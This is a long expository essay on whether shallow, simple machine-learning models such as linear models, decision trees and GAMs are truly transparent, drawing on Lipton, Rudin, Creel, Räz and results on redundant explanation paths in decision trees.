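# Glass-Box and Black-Box Models: Is a Simple, Shallow Architecture Enough for Transparency?

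## What glass-box, black-box and shallow mean

In machine learning, a glass-box model is one whose users claim that its own structure serves as its explanation. A black-box model is one that a person cannot follow by reading it, or one whose owner keeps its workings secret. The terms come up when software makes predictions about people who may want to know the reasons, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, whether a borrower will default, or how ill a patient is. Glass-box models are also called white-box, transparent or inherently interpretable. The usual examples are small and have few steps between input and output. Whether this smallness, or "shallowness", is what makes them clear depends partly on how the terms are defined, which varies between authors.

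### How common models turn inputs into an output

A learned model is a function f_θ(x), where x stands for the inputs (an applicant's income and debts, say) and θ for adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to set θ so that the function's outputs are close to those outcomes. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) gives a typical measure of the error for one example, ½(y − d)², where y is the output and d is the true value. The algorithm adjusts θ to make the total error over all the examples small. After training, θ stays fixed, and the model is a procedure for computing an output from the inputs.

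The oldest type of model is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. A logistic model passes the resulting sum s through the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any number into a probability. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a logistic model that fits on an index card. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release, using five yes/no conditions that each add or subtract one point. An algorithm chose both the conditions and the points. Release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds a point, release at 40 or later subtracts one, and the other three conditions concern earlier arrests. Someone released at 20 with no earlier arrests scores 1, a risk of 50.0%. Someone released at 45 with the same record scores −1, a risk of 11.9%. These percentages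 come from the logistic function with s equal to the score minus one.

A decision tree is a branching set of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the path ends at a leaf that holds the output. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits determines the output. Rudin's example, which an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida, has three rules. The first predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20. The second predicts one for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and the third for anyone with more than three. If no rule fits, the list predicts no arrest.

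A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the linear model's weights with curves. Each input has its own curve, and the curve's height at the input's value is what that input adds to the total. The output is this total, sometimes after a final transformation such as the logistic function. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In a GAM, the effect of age can rise, flatten and then fall, and a reader can still look at the age curve on its own.

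Tree ensembles combine many trees. A random forest, for example, grows each tree on a different sample of the training data, then averages the trees' outputs or takes a vote. Each tree may be easy to read, but the combined result of several hundred is not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely used survey from 2019, takes the strict view that combining trees loses every transparent property a single tree has.

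A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. One common choice, described in Fleuret's *Benefits of depth*, is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the non-linear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum. The layers between the inputs and the output are called hidden because their values are neither inputs, which come with labels such as "age", nor the output, and training gives them no labels of their own.

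### Glass boxes and two kinds of black box

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) lists linear regression, decision trees and GAMs as glass-box models and calls their explanations "lossless", meaning that reading the model gives its exact logic without an additional explanation module. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) instead describes glass-box models as predictors constrained to be additive, that is, to be a sum of simple terms. A GAM is additive by definition, but an ordinary decision tree is not in general a sum of one-input terms, because the effect of one answer can depend on the answers before it. The standard examples therefore rest on two different ideas of a glass box, a model whose steps can be followed and a model whose inputs can be considered one at a time.

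In a third definition, from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a black box is a model whose decision process is opaque to its stakeholders, "temporarily or persistently", and a glass box is one that developers and experts in the subject can understand directly, whether at once or after some work. On this view, whether a model is a black box or a glass box depends on who is trying to understand it, and can change without any change in the model. That seems right, and it means that an architecture diagram alone can't establish whether a model is transparent. According to the 2019 survey, even a logistic regression may need a visual explanation when the audience has no training in statistics.

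"Black box" is also ambiguous because, as Rudin notes, it can mean a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that is proprietary and hidden from outsiders. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Yet experts designed it by hand rather than with a standard learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would be interpretable if it were public. If so, COMPAS is a black box only because it is proprietary, whereas a large neural network whose developers publish every weight is one only because it is too complicated.

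People can also do different things about the two kinds of opacity. Rudin notes that someone studying a complicated but open model at least knows which variables it uses and what form it has, and can try to analyse its parts. If a model is simple but secret, an outsider may not even be able to submit test cases. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, because a company that profits from a secret formula has an incentive to make it long so that rivals can't easily reverse-engineer it.

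Publishing the weights therefore removes the second reason but not the first. Consider a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output. Counting constants, it has 20,301 parameters: 10,100 for each hidden layer and 101 for the output. Somebody with the full list can compute the output for any input, change any weight and see what happens. But they still lack an explanation, short enough to hold in mind, of which features of an input lead to which output and why.

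Lack of access to a model is easily confused with difficulty in following how it works. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) puts common large language models among those that users can neither interpret nor explain, because users do not have access to them. That is a fair description of a model behind a company's interface. If the company released the weights, the description would no longer apply, but the model would be no easier to follow. The release would still matter for laboratory analysis of networks, because researchers would have the weights to study.

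### Two meanings of "shallow"

In neural network theory, "shallow" refers to the number of layers, but authors set the limit differently. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019) defines shallow networks as those with exactly one hidden layer. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) notes that the word has no uniform meaning and uses it for networks with zero or one hidden layer. Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, counts the non-linear operations composed in sequence and calls one to three levels shallow, which includes networks with two hidden layers. Schmidhuber asked specialists where shallow learning ends and deep learning begins, but got no conclusive answer. He declined to set a boundary himself, saying only that problems of depth greater than ten require "very deep" learning.

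Surveys of explanation methods often use "shallow" in a different sense. In the 2019 survey, shallow machine learning covers every model that is not built from layers of neural units. This includes single decision trees, but also tree ensembles and support vector machines, which separate two classes by placing a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, often in a space of many dimensions. The survey lists tree ensembles and support vector machines among the models that need a separate explanation after training. "Shallow" in this sense therefore does not imply "transparent", and the survey does not suggest that it does. To interpret the claim that "shallow models are interpretable", a reader needs to know which shallow models the writer means.

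Sometimes both senses turn up in one place. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning in Remote Sensing* (2017) defines shallow learning by a count of layers, usually at most one or two, and then gives support vector machines, hidden Markov models and logistic regression as examples. The overlap is real, because a logistic model is the same thing as a network with no hidden layer and one logistic output unit. But a forest of 500 trees has no layers of neural units to count, and a network with one hidden layer is shallow for the theorist and falls outside shallow learning for the 2019 survey. (Decision trees have a depth of their own, the number of questions on the longest path, and a "shallow tree" is one in which that number is small.)

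Even among neural networks, a shallow one can have more parts than a deep one. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* considers functions with a compositional structure, meaning functions built from smaller functions that each take only a few inputs. Shallow and deep networks can approximate these equally well, but the shallow network needs many more parameters. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* reports a larger gap for some functions, where the number of units a shallow network needs grows exponentially. But adding layers can also make a network's output more irregular. Fleuret measures this irregularity by counting the straight pieces in the output's graph, and the bound on that count grows linearly with the width of the layers and exponentially with their number. Cutting layers to make a network readable may therefore produce a less irregular function or a far wider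 network, depending on the task.

### Explanations that come after training

When people cannot read a model directly, they can use a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. The most direct kind is a surrogate model, which *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes as a decision tree or linear model that approximates the black box, either everywhere or near one case. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model around a single prediction of the black box. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each input a score for one prediction, and the scores add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one.

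*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that post-hoc explanations approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to the original model. This is a fair objection to a surrogate tree built only from the model's inputs and outputs, but it seems too broad for the whole field. Some methods in the 2019 survey use a network's own units and weights to trace an output back, layer by layer, and estimate how much each input contributed. These methods are connected to the original model, though they can still mislead.

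The standard measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the original model computes. Rudin points out that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original model superfluous, and that one which agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives a wrong account of the other 10% of cases. She recommends using a model that needs no surrogate.

### One alarm in three architectures

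A small example shows how hard it is to say which models those are. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of three warning signs is present. The variables x1, x2 and x3 represent the signs, and each equals 1 if its sign is present and 0 if not.

The alarm can be written as a linear threshold that sounds the alarm if x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 1. It can also be written as a chain-shaped decision tree that checks the three signs in order, sounds the alarm at the first one present, and stays silent if all are absent. Or it can be written as a neural network with a single hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2 − x3), and an output that sounds the alarm when h is below 0.5.

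Here are all three at work on two inputs, one with no signs and one with the second and third.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Linear threshold | Chain-shaped tree | Network with one hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Sum is 0, less than 1: silent | No, no, no: silent | h = max(0, 1) = 1, not below 0.5: silent |
| (0, 1, 1) | Sum is 2, at least 1: alarm | No, yes: alarm | h = max(0, −1) = 0, below 0.5: alarm |

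Each of the other six inputs contains at least one sign, and one sign is enough to bring the sum to 1, produce a "yes" somewhere along the chain, and reduce h to 0. The three forms therefore agree on all eight inputs, so they compute the same function with different architectures.

The labels still separate the three forms. A theorist of networks would call the third shallow, since it has one hidden layer, but the 2019 survey would not class it as shallow machine learning. Read literally, the survey's classification puts even small multi-layer networks among the models that need a post hoc explanation, while the threshold and the tree need none. That classification was presumably meant for larger networks. Nothing about this network is obscure once the reader notices that h equals 1 when all the signs are absent and 0 otherwise, so the hidden unit is an "all clear" signal. Noticing this takes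 a moment's work that the other two forms do not require, and it is possible because the network has one hidden unit and three inputs with plain meanings.

A surrogate would be a poor substitute for examining the alarm directly. The rule "sound the alarm if the first or second sign is present" matches the alarm on seven of the eight inputs, all but (0, 0, 1). If the third sign never occurs alone in the data, the rule will match every recorded case and its fidelity will look perfect, even though it ignores the third sign, which the alarm uses.

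When the alarm uses only three signs, nobody needs the surrogate to understand it, whichever form the alarm takes. It is much less clear that people could do without one if the alarm used three hundred signs with unequal weights, a tree with thousands of leaves, or a single hidden layer of ten thousand units. Yet the first and last of these have no more layers than the three-sign versions. Which properties of a model, if any, remove the need for a separate explanation?

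## The criteria by which a model is called transparent

Many accounts of transparency start from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton noticed that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and he concluded that it covered several different ideas. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation. He then asked whether a person must understand the whole model, its individual parts, or the algorithm that trained it for the model to count as transparent.

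### Lipton's three levels

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through, in reasonable time, every calculation that leads to the output. By this test, an interpretable model is a simple one, which fits the common opinion that a linear model with few non-zero weights is easier to interpret than one that uses every available input.

Decision trees show that a model can be simple in two ways. As a tree gets deeper, the total number of questions in it may grow much faster than the number on the path from the root to any one leaf. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability has two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation behind a single prediction. Someone who must approve a model before a bank uses it needs to read all of it, while a borrower checking one refusal needs only the calculation for that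 case.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A tree node that picks out "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" has one, and so does a weight that a reader can take as the strength of an association. The inputs must be meaningful too, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Lipton warns that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

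Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. For a linear model, training provably reaches a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Deep networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. This level of transparency has no bearing on whether anyone can understand the trained model.

Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is vague, but he thinks the vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude because human cognition is limited. A model of any type can grow past whatever limit one picks, so he concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could each be less transparent than a compact neural network.

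### Sorting models by family

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* adopts Lipton's three levels of transparency and applies them to eleven types of model in a table, which also states whether each type needs post hoc analysis. Such analysis is "not needed" for linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours, rule-based learners, GAMs and Bayesian models (which link variables by conditional probabilities). It is "needed" for tree ensembles, support vector machines and three types of neural network, all of which also get a cross at every level.

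For the six approved families, the middle columns describe what happens as a model grows, and they fit badly with the last column. A small rule set is simulatable, but a larger one is only decomposable, because a reader has to break it into chunks. When the rules become too many and too complicated for that, a reader needs mathematical tools to inspect the model's behaviour. The last column still reads "not needed" at that size, although using mathematical tools to inspect a trained model seems to be post hoc analysis. The survey's text is more careful than its table. Besides the concession about lay audiences, it includes the caveat that a linear model loses simulatability if it is too large to think about as a whole, and decomposability if its inputs are hard to understand.

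The survey also changes what the levels mean. It defines algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output, which requires a model that mathematical analysis can fully explore. Yet it keeps Lipton's example, the well-understood error surface of a linear model, which concerns training. It also nests the levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent, which Lipton's definitions don't imply.

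Other authors also classify models by family. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) recognises trees, rules and linear models as the interpretable types, though it remarks that ordered rule lists may be harder to read than ordinary rules. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) argues that opacity is often inherent in the function space, the set of functions that a type of model can compute. It classifies neural models, support vector machines and ensembles as uninterpretable.

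The three-sign alarm is a problem for this view. A linear threshold, a tree and a small network all compute it, so the function belongs to all three spaces, and it can't be opaque because it belongs to one and clear because it belongs to another. Guidotti and colleagues are presumably generalising about typical members of each space, which is reasonable but doesn't settle whether any particular model is transparent.

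### Eight models by size and by length of calculation

Suppose that a person takes five seconds for each arithmetic step or yes/no question, and that the inputs have plain meanings except where noted in the table. In a "full" tree, every path has the maximum length.

| Model | Size | Steps for one prediction | Time by hand | Post hoc analysis, according to the survey's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
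| Linear, 5 inputs | 6 numbers | 10 | 50 seconds | Not needed |
| Linear, 500 inputs | 501 numbers | 1,000 | 83 minutes | Not needed |
| Full tree, depth 3 | 7 questions | 3 | 15 seconds | Not needed |
| Full tree, depth 20 | 1,048,575 questions | 20 | 100 seconds | Not needed |
| Nearest neighbours, 10,000 stored cases with 5 inputs | 60,000 values | At least 140,000 | Over 8 days | Not needed |
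| Linear, 5 engineered features | 6 numbers | 10, once the features are known | 50 seconds | Not needed |
| Average of two one-split trees | 2 questions | 4 | 20 seconds | Needed |
| Alarm network with one hidden unit | 5 numbers | 5 | 25 seconds | Needed |

The two ordinary linear models have the same form, and their weights have the same kind of meaning, so the one with 500 inputs is still decomposable. It is also still algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense, as long as the data determine a unique set of weights, which they don't if the inputs outnumber the training cases or one input copies another. But it is no longer simulatable, since 83 minutes of arithmetic is too long for most purposes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a history of the field by Molnar and colleagues, likewise describes linear models with hundreds of features and complex interactions, as well as deep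 trees, as no longer very interpretable. It also notes that a reader can analyse one component without understanding the entire model, which is a good reason not to call the larger linear model a black box.

The depth-20 tree has about two thousand times as many parts as the 500-input linear model, but a person can work out a prediction from it fifty times faster, so Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability rank these models in opposite orders. Trees of the same depth can also differ in size. A chain-shaped tree of depth 20, built like the alarm's, has only 20 questions. A short path isn't always a good explanation either. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a path can contain arbitrarily many conditions that are redundant as reasons for the prediction.

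A nearest-neighbour model compares a new case with every stored one and lets the K most similar cases vote. According to the survey, its transparency depends on the features, the distance measure and K, and a very high K prevents simulation. The number of stored cases seems at least as important. With K = 3, a lender can show a rejected applicant the three past borrowers whose defaults led to the rejection, but the applicant would need more than eight days to check by hand that no other stored cases are nearer.

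Engineered features raise a different problem. If each of the five inputs is, say, the variance of a patient's heart rate over six hours divided by the logarithm of age, a person can calculate the model's output in under a minute without knowing what it means. Such a model is simulatable but not decomposable, which contradicts the survey's nesting unless "simulating" a model includes understanding it. Lipton observes that linear models often need such features to perform as well as deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs. Choosing a linear model for its transparency may therefore move the difficulty from the model to its inputs.

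Raw inputs can make a model just as hard to interpret. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a linear classifier for images of handwritten digits, with one weight per pixel. Each weight has an exact formal meaning, but according to the post, the weights are hard to interpret by themselves because a single pixel of a large image represents so little.

The survey's table lists post hoc analysis as "needed" for tree ensembles and "not needed" for GAMs, but a model can be both. Suppose one tree gives a default risk of 10% if a borrower's income is above 30,000 and 30% if not, and another gives 40% if the borrower has missed a payment and 10% if not. An ensemble that averages the two can only give 10%, 20%, 25% or 35%, and a reader can list which borrowers get which. Since each tree uses one input, this ensemble is also a GAM, with one step-shaped curve for income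 and another for missed payments.

Size alone does not make an ensemble hard to read. A thousand one-split trees on ten inputs still add up to ten step-shaped curves. These curves are no longer enough to describe the model once individual trees split on several inputs along a path, since such trees are not additive in general. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* puts tree ensembles among the "somewhat interpretable" models, which describes such a mixed family more fairly than a row of crosses.

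The alarm network is simulatable, and it is decomposable once a reader sees that the hidden unit means "all clear". Even at this size, it is not algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense. Doubling the hidden unit's weights, its constant and the cut-off changes the parameters but not the function, so training has no unique solution. The bare linear threshold also lacks a unique solution. The survey counts a single perceptron, which has no hidden layer, as simulatable.

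The 500-input linear model in the table is as shallow as a model can be in the network theorist's sense, yet it needs 1,000 steps. The number of layers measures how many operations must follow one another, but doesn't limit how many happen within a layer. Having few layers therefore saves time for a computer that does each layer's sums in parallel, but not for a person working by hand, who has to do every sum in turn.

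### Sparsity, structure and the reader

If size is the obstacle, the obvious remedy is a smaller model. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) remarks that interpretability in linear models often amounts to sparsity, meaning few non-zero coefficients. Setting 495 of the 500 weights to zero would cut the calculation from 83 minutes to 50 seconds. But *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, holds that sparsity is rarely the only consideration, though a sparse model often leaves room for other constraints. Rudin thinks these should come from the domain. A lender, for instance, might require that the estimated risk never falls when an applicant's debts rise.

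Constraints of this kind can help a reader understand a model more than a smaller parameter count does. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) scores models on how many inputs they use, how many interactions they contain and how many inputs have effects that change direction. A model with a few inputs that all have rising effects and don't interact can be described in one sentence: raising any input raises the prediction, whatever the values of the others. The paper warns that a model with low scores can still be complex. For example, an input's effect could be a rising curve with hundreds of irregular steps.

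These criteria describe the model, but others refer to its reader. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) uses a definition inspired by Rudin, in which interpretability is proportional to a person's capacity to understand a predictor's decision process, on a given task, from the predictor alone. It calls the person who assesses this the judge. The 2019 survey likewise defines explainability relative to an audience. Such definitions risk making it impossible to be wrong about having understood a model, which would make the criterion useless for settling disputes. Experimenters can reduce that risk by measuring what people can do with a model.

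The 2026 physics review mentioned above also distinguishes interpretability from explainability. A model is interpretable if a user can follow how its outputs depend on its inputs and parameters, and explainable if the user can connect this dependence with existing knowledge of the subject. (Elsewhere, "explainable" usually refers to post hoc methods.) For example, cosmologists describe the density of dark matter halos with simple formulas such as a double power law. They know how each parameter changes the result but can't say why halos have this shape, so the formula is interpretable but largely unexplained. Similarly, anyone can see from Rudin's index card that release before the age of 25 adds a point, but the card doesn't explain why younger people should be arrested more often.

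The review also calls interpretability and explainability deliberate modelling choices rather than inherent properties. This seems only partly right, because a designer may choose to limit a model to five inputs, but having five inputs is then a property of the model.

### Three philosophers on what transparency requires

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that a model is not transparent just because a person can follow one input through to its output, since that path may happen to be easy. A program's only traceable path might be one that ends immediately in an error message. Lipton's wording leaves open whether a person must be able to trace one path or all of them. Creel argues that even tracing them all would be a poor substitute for knowing how the parts work together. The depth-20 tree supports her argument. No path takes longer than 100 seconds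 to trace, but tracing all 1,048,576 of them would take more than three years without a break, and the reader would have only individual results, with no account of how the whole tree works.

Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on particular hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, knew their algorithm but not everything the code was doing with it. They implemented the same model in two standard cosmology packages and found coding errors only when they compared the results. In these terms, a large neural network lacks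 functional transparency even if its weights are published.

Run transparency is the difficult criterion for glass-box models, because reading the model can't provide it. Creel's example is a recidivism score that uses the number of earlier arrests in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. Rudin's index card also uses earlier arrests, and a reader can work through the entire card in seconds without learning how those arrests came about. By contrast, Google researchers learned about the training data of a deep image classifier by generating pictures of what it treated as a dumbbell. The pictures included arms, which suggested that the training data had few or no pictures of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

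Creel's account is weakest on post hoc methods. She says LIME increases functional transparency for a single decision, but grants that the original system never builds LIME's linear model. If functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, an approximation can provide it only to the extent that it is faithful. The two-sign surrogate for the alarm, for example, usually gives the right answer but uses a different algorithm from the alarm's.

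Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, starts from models that nearly everyone finds clear and asks why they are clear. He limits the question to what he calls functional interpretability, which means understanding the function a trained model computes. People understand this function to the extent that they can grasp it, for instance by predicting how changing an input changes the output, or by anticipating the function's general behaviour without calculating. A feeling of understanding doesn't count, because Räz requires a grasp that people can teach and check in one another, which partly answers the worry about judges who can never be wrong.

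Linear models do well on this test because their graph is a flat surface, each weight has a direct meaning, the inputs contribute separately, and the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere. The last property explains much of the appeal of even the 500-input model. If the weight on one input is 2, raising that input by 1 raises the output by 2, whatever the other 499 inputs are. A reader can know this without 83 minutes of arithmetic. In a deep tree, the same change may reverse the decision for one applicant and do nothing for another.

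The property is easy to lose, though. On Rudin's index card, every point adds the same amount to the sum, but going from a score of −1 to 0 raises the risk from 11.9% to 26.9%, and going from 0 to 1 raises it to 50.0%. The rule is therefore uniform only for readers who think in points rather than probabilities.

Räz accepts Lipton's point that many inputs make a linear model harder to grasp, but replies that this is true of every type of model. He sets aside fragile weights and engineered features because he thinks they affect what we can learn about the world from a model, not our understanding of the model itself. This is convincing for fragile weights but less so for engineered features, since a reader who doesn't know what an input stands for grasps the function only as a formula. Räz says that simple isn't easy because linear models and decision trees are clear in such different ways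 that they amount to two paradigms of interpretability. If so, no single constraint on form, such as few layers or additivity, is likely to capture what glass-box models have in common.

Krishnan raises a more radical doubt in *Against Interpretability* (2020), challenging the general agreement that machine learning has a black-box problem and that the problem is important. According to Räz's summary, Krishnan holds that interpretability has no clear meaning and questions whether it matters in its own right. The challenge is strongest where people ask for transparency but want something else. A regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination can compare refusal rates between groups without reading the model, and even a perfectly readable model can discriminate. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton similarly complains that researchers fail to ask what purpose their interpretability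 serves. He had also noted earlier that human beings, including those hospitals employ, meet none of his three levels.

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it threatens a model's ability to work beyond the cases it learned from, or clinicians' ability to make good decisions with it. Testing at other hospitals might establish the first without anyone inspecting the model. But some purposes do seem to require inspecting it. A borrower who wants to contest a loan refusal has to know which inputs counted and in which direction, which overall accuracy figures don't show. Krishnan's challenge is a good reason to ask for transparency less often, and to name the purpose when asking.

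### A property of the model or a relation

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that "transparency" can refer either to properties of AI systems or to what humans are in a position to know. Both senses apply to a tree with 1,048,575 questions. The number of questions is a property of the tree and is the same for every reader, but whether it is too many depends on what the reader wants to find out.

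A loan officer might have two models of default risk, the linear one with 500 inputs and the full tree of depth 20. Working out the prediction for one applicant takes 100 seconds with the tree and 83 minutes with the linear model. Working out how that prediction would change with 1,000 less debt then takes one multiplication with the linear model and up to 20 more questions with the tree. To find out whether lower debt could ever count against anybody, the officer only has to check the sign of one weight in the linear model, provided that debt enters the model through a single input. With the other model, the officer may have to examine questions throughout the tree, and just reading each question once would take about 60 days.

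So a model's family does matter, because it largely determines which questions have short answers, while its size determines whether a person can work through the long answers. Räz's chapter *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024) proposes something similar, distinguishing types of interpretability by which part of machine learning we want to explain and which part we use to explain it. On this view, transparency is a relation between a model, a reader and a question, but it isn't a matter of taste. Any officer who understands a minus sign can answer the debt question from the linear model, but none could answer it in an afternoon by reading through the tree.

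## Proofs about how hard simple models are to explain

Many people regard decision trees as self-explanatory because the answers on the path from the root to the leaf give a reason for each prediction. Logicians have compared these paths with the shortest reasons sufficient for the same predictions. Complexity theorists have worked out how long a computer would need, in the worst case, to find such reasons in trees, linear models and neural networks. Their results support parts of the usual ranking of models by transparency and contradict others.

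### Redundant questions on a tree path

When only the third sign is present, the input to the three-sign alarm is (0, 0, 1), and the chain-shaped tree reaches the alarm through three conditions: x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. The first two are redundant, because x3 = 1 sounds the alarm whatever the other two values are. A set of input values that fixes the output in this way is called a sufficient reason.

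If the alarm has m signs and only the last one tested is present, the path has m conditions, of which m − 1 are redundant. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that every correct tree for this function has such a path, as long as no path tests the same sign twice. Whichever sign is tested first, its presence settles the output and its absence leaves the same problem with one sign fewer, so the tree has to be a chain. This is true of even the smallest possible trees, so a better learning algorithm can't remove the redundancy. The reason is always a single condition while the path has m, so a path can be any number of times longer than the reason.

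A path is irreducible if dropping any of its conditions would allow a different output. Some functions have trees in which every path is irreducible. For example, the tree for "if x1 is present, copy x2; otherwise copy x3" has four paths with two conditions each, and every condition is needed. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree is free of redundancy only if its paths amount to a set of rules that never overlap and contain nothing superfluous. They argue that so few functions can be written this way that a learned tree is very unlikely to represent one.

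A tree can be free of redundancy and still be unreadable. Suppose a tree determines whether the number of signs present, out of a possible twenty, is odd. Changing any one sign changes the answer, so every path has to check all twenty. None of the tree's 1,048,576 paths contains a redundant condition, but there are too many for anyone to read.

### How often redundancy occurs

Izza and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. One, from the company Interpretable AI, searches for optimal trees and is marketed for its readable results; they limited its trees to six levels. The other, ITI, is a conventional tree learner, which they ran with pruning to keep the trees shallow. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the first program's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's had at least one redundant input. In some trees the share was above 85%.

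One exception is the first program's tree for the pendigits dataset, which has 61 paths, none of them redundant, so such trees aren't quite as rare as the theoretical argument suggests. On average, the redundant paths covered only 20.1% of the possible inputs for the first program and 37.7% for ITI. These figures include combinations of input values that may never occur, so they don't measure how many real patients or borrowers would get an overlong reason.

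In deep trees, a path can be much longer than the reason for its prediction. In a 48-level ITI tree for thyroid data, one path has 40 tests, but an irreducible reason for the same prediction uses only five or six inputs. Part of this difference probably arises because ITI's trees often test the same input several times on one path.

Trees designed to be small are a harder test of the claim that redundancy is everywhere. Rudin helped develop OSDT, an algorithm that finds provably optimal sparse trees. Izza and colleagues examined four published trees from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, and found redundancy in 55% to 75% of the paths. Four trees are a small sample, but they come from research that explicitly aimed to make trees easy to interpret.

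One of the four is a tree with only five leaves that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. Among the others, it predicts no arrest for those over 25. If a younger defendant has a record of juvenile crimes, the tree predicts an arrest, and if not, it predicts one only for those with two or three priors. For a 20-year-old with two priors and no juvenile crimes, the path to the predicted arrest includes the answer about juvenile crimes, but age and priors alone determine the prediction, which would be the same if the defendant had a juvenile record.

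A defendant who sees only the path might conclude that a clean juvenile record affected the result, or even that it counted against them. Someone with the whole tree can find the mistake in a few seconds. The redundancy in this tree is therefore a mild problem for an official who has approved the tree, but a more serious one for someone given only one path as an explanation. Izza and colleagues similarly argue that in medicine, unnecessary conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

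### Shortening the path after training

Their remedy is an algorithm that reduces a path to an irreducible reason. For every path that leads to a different output, it lists the inputs on which that path conflicts with the original one. A sufficient reason must keep at least one input from each list, since otherwise a case could satisfy the reason and still follow the other path. The algorithm starts with all the inputs on the original path and drops them one at a time, restoring any input whose removal would leave the reason with nothing from one of the lists.

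Two paths lead to "no arrest". The one for people over 25 conflicts with the 20-year-old defendant's path only on age. The other, for younger people with at most one prior, conflicts with it only on priors. The reason must therefore keep age and priors, but it can drop juvenile crimes.

The number of steps is at most proportional to the number of nodes in the tree times the number of inputs. In the experiments, removing the redundancy from one of the first program's trees took 0.06 seconds on average, while training a tree took 70 seconds.

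This is a post hoc explanation in the sense that a separate procedure produces it after training. It avoids the main weakness of LIME and surrogate trees because the reason it gives is exact and holds for every possible case that meets the conditions. It conflicts with the survey table that lists further analysis as "not needed" for decision trees. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees do need explaining in practice. They think trees have a good reputation because a computer can explain them rigorously and quickly, not because their paths are naturally short.

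That conclusion is too strong for a five-leaf tree. A path is always a sufficient reason for the prediction, even when it includes unnecessary conditions, and in a small tree a reader can spot those by eye. The conclusion is more convincing for a tree with thousands of leaves, where checking whether one condition is unnecessary means comparing the path with every path that leads to a different prediction. A person could follow a path in such a tree but would need the algorithm to find out which conditions mattered.

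### Four questions and the time they take

If trees deserve their reputation because computers can explain them quickly, other models should be compared with them on the same basis. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with their size. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. For a problem of size 100, an algorithm whose number of steps is the square of the size takes 10,000 steps, while one that tries every combination of 100 yes/no inputs takes about 10³⁰.

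NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one might take a very long time. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find how many solutions there are rather than whether there is one.

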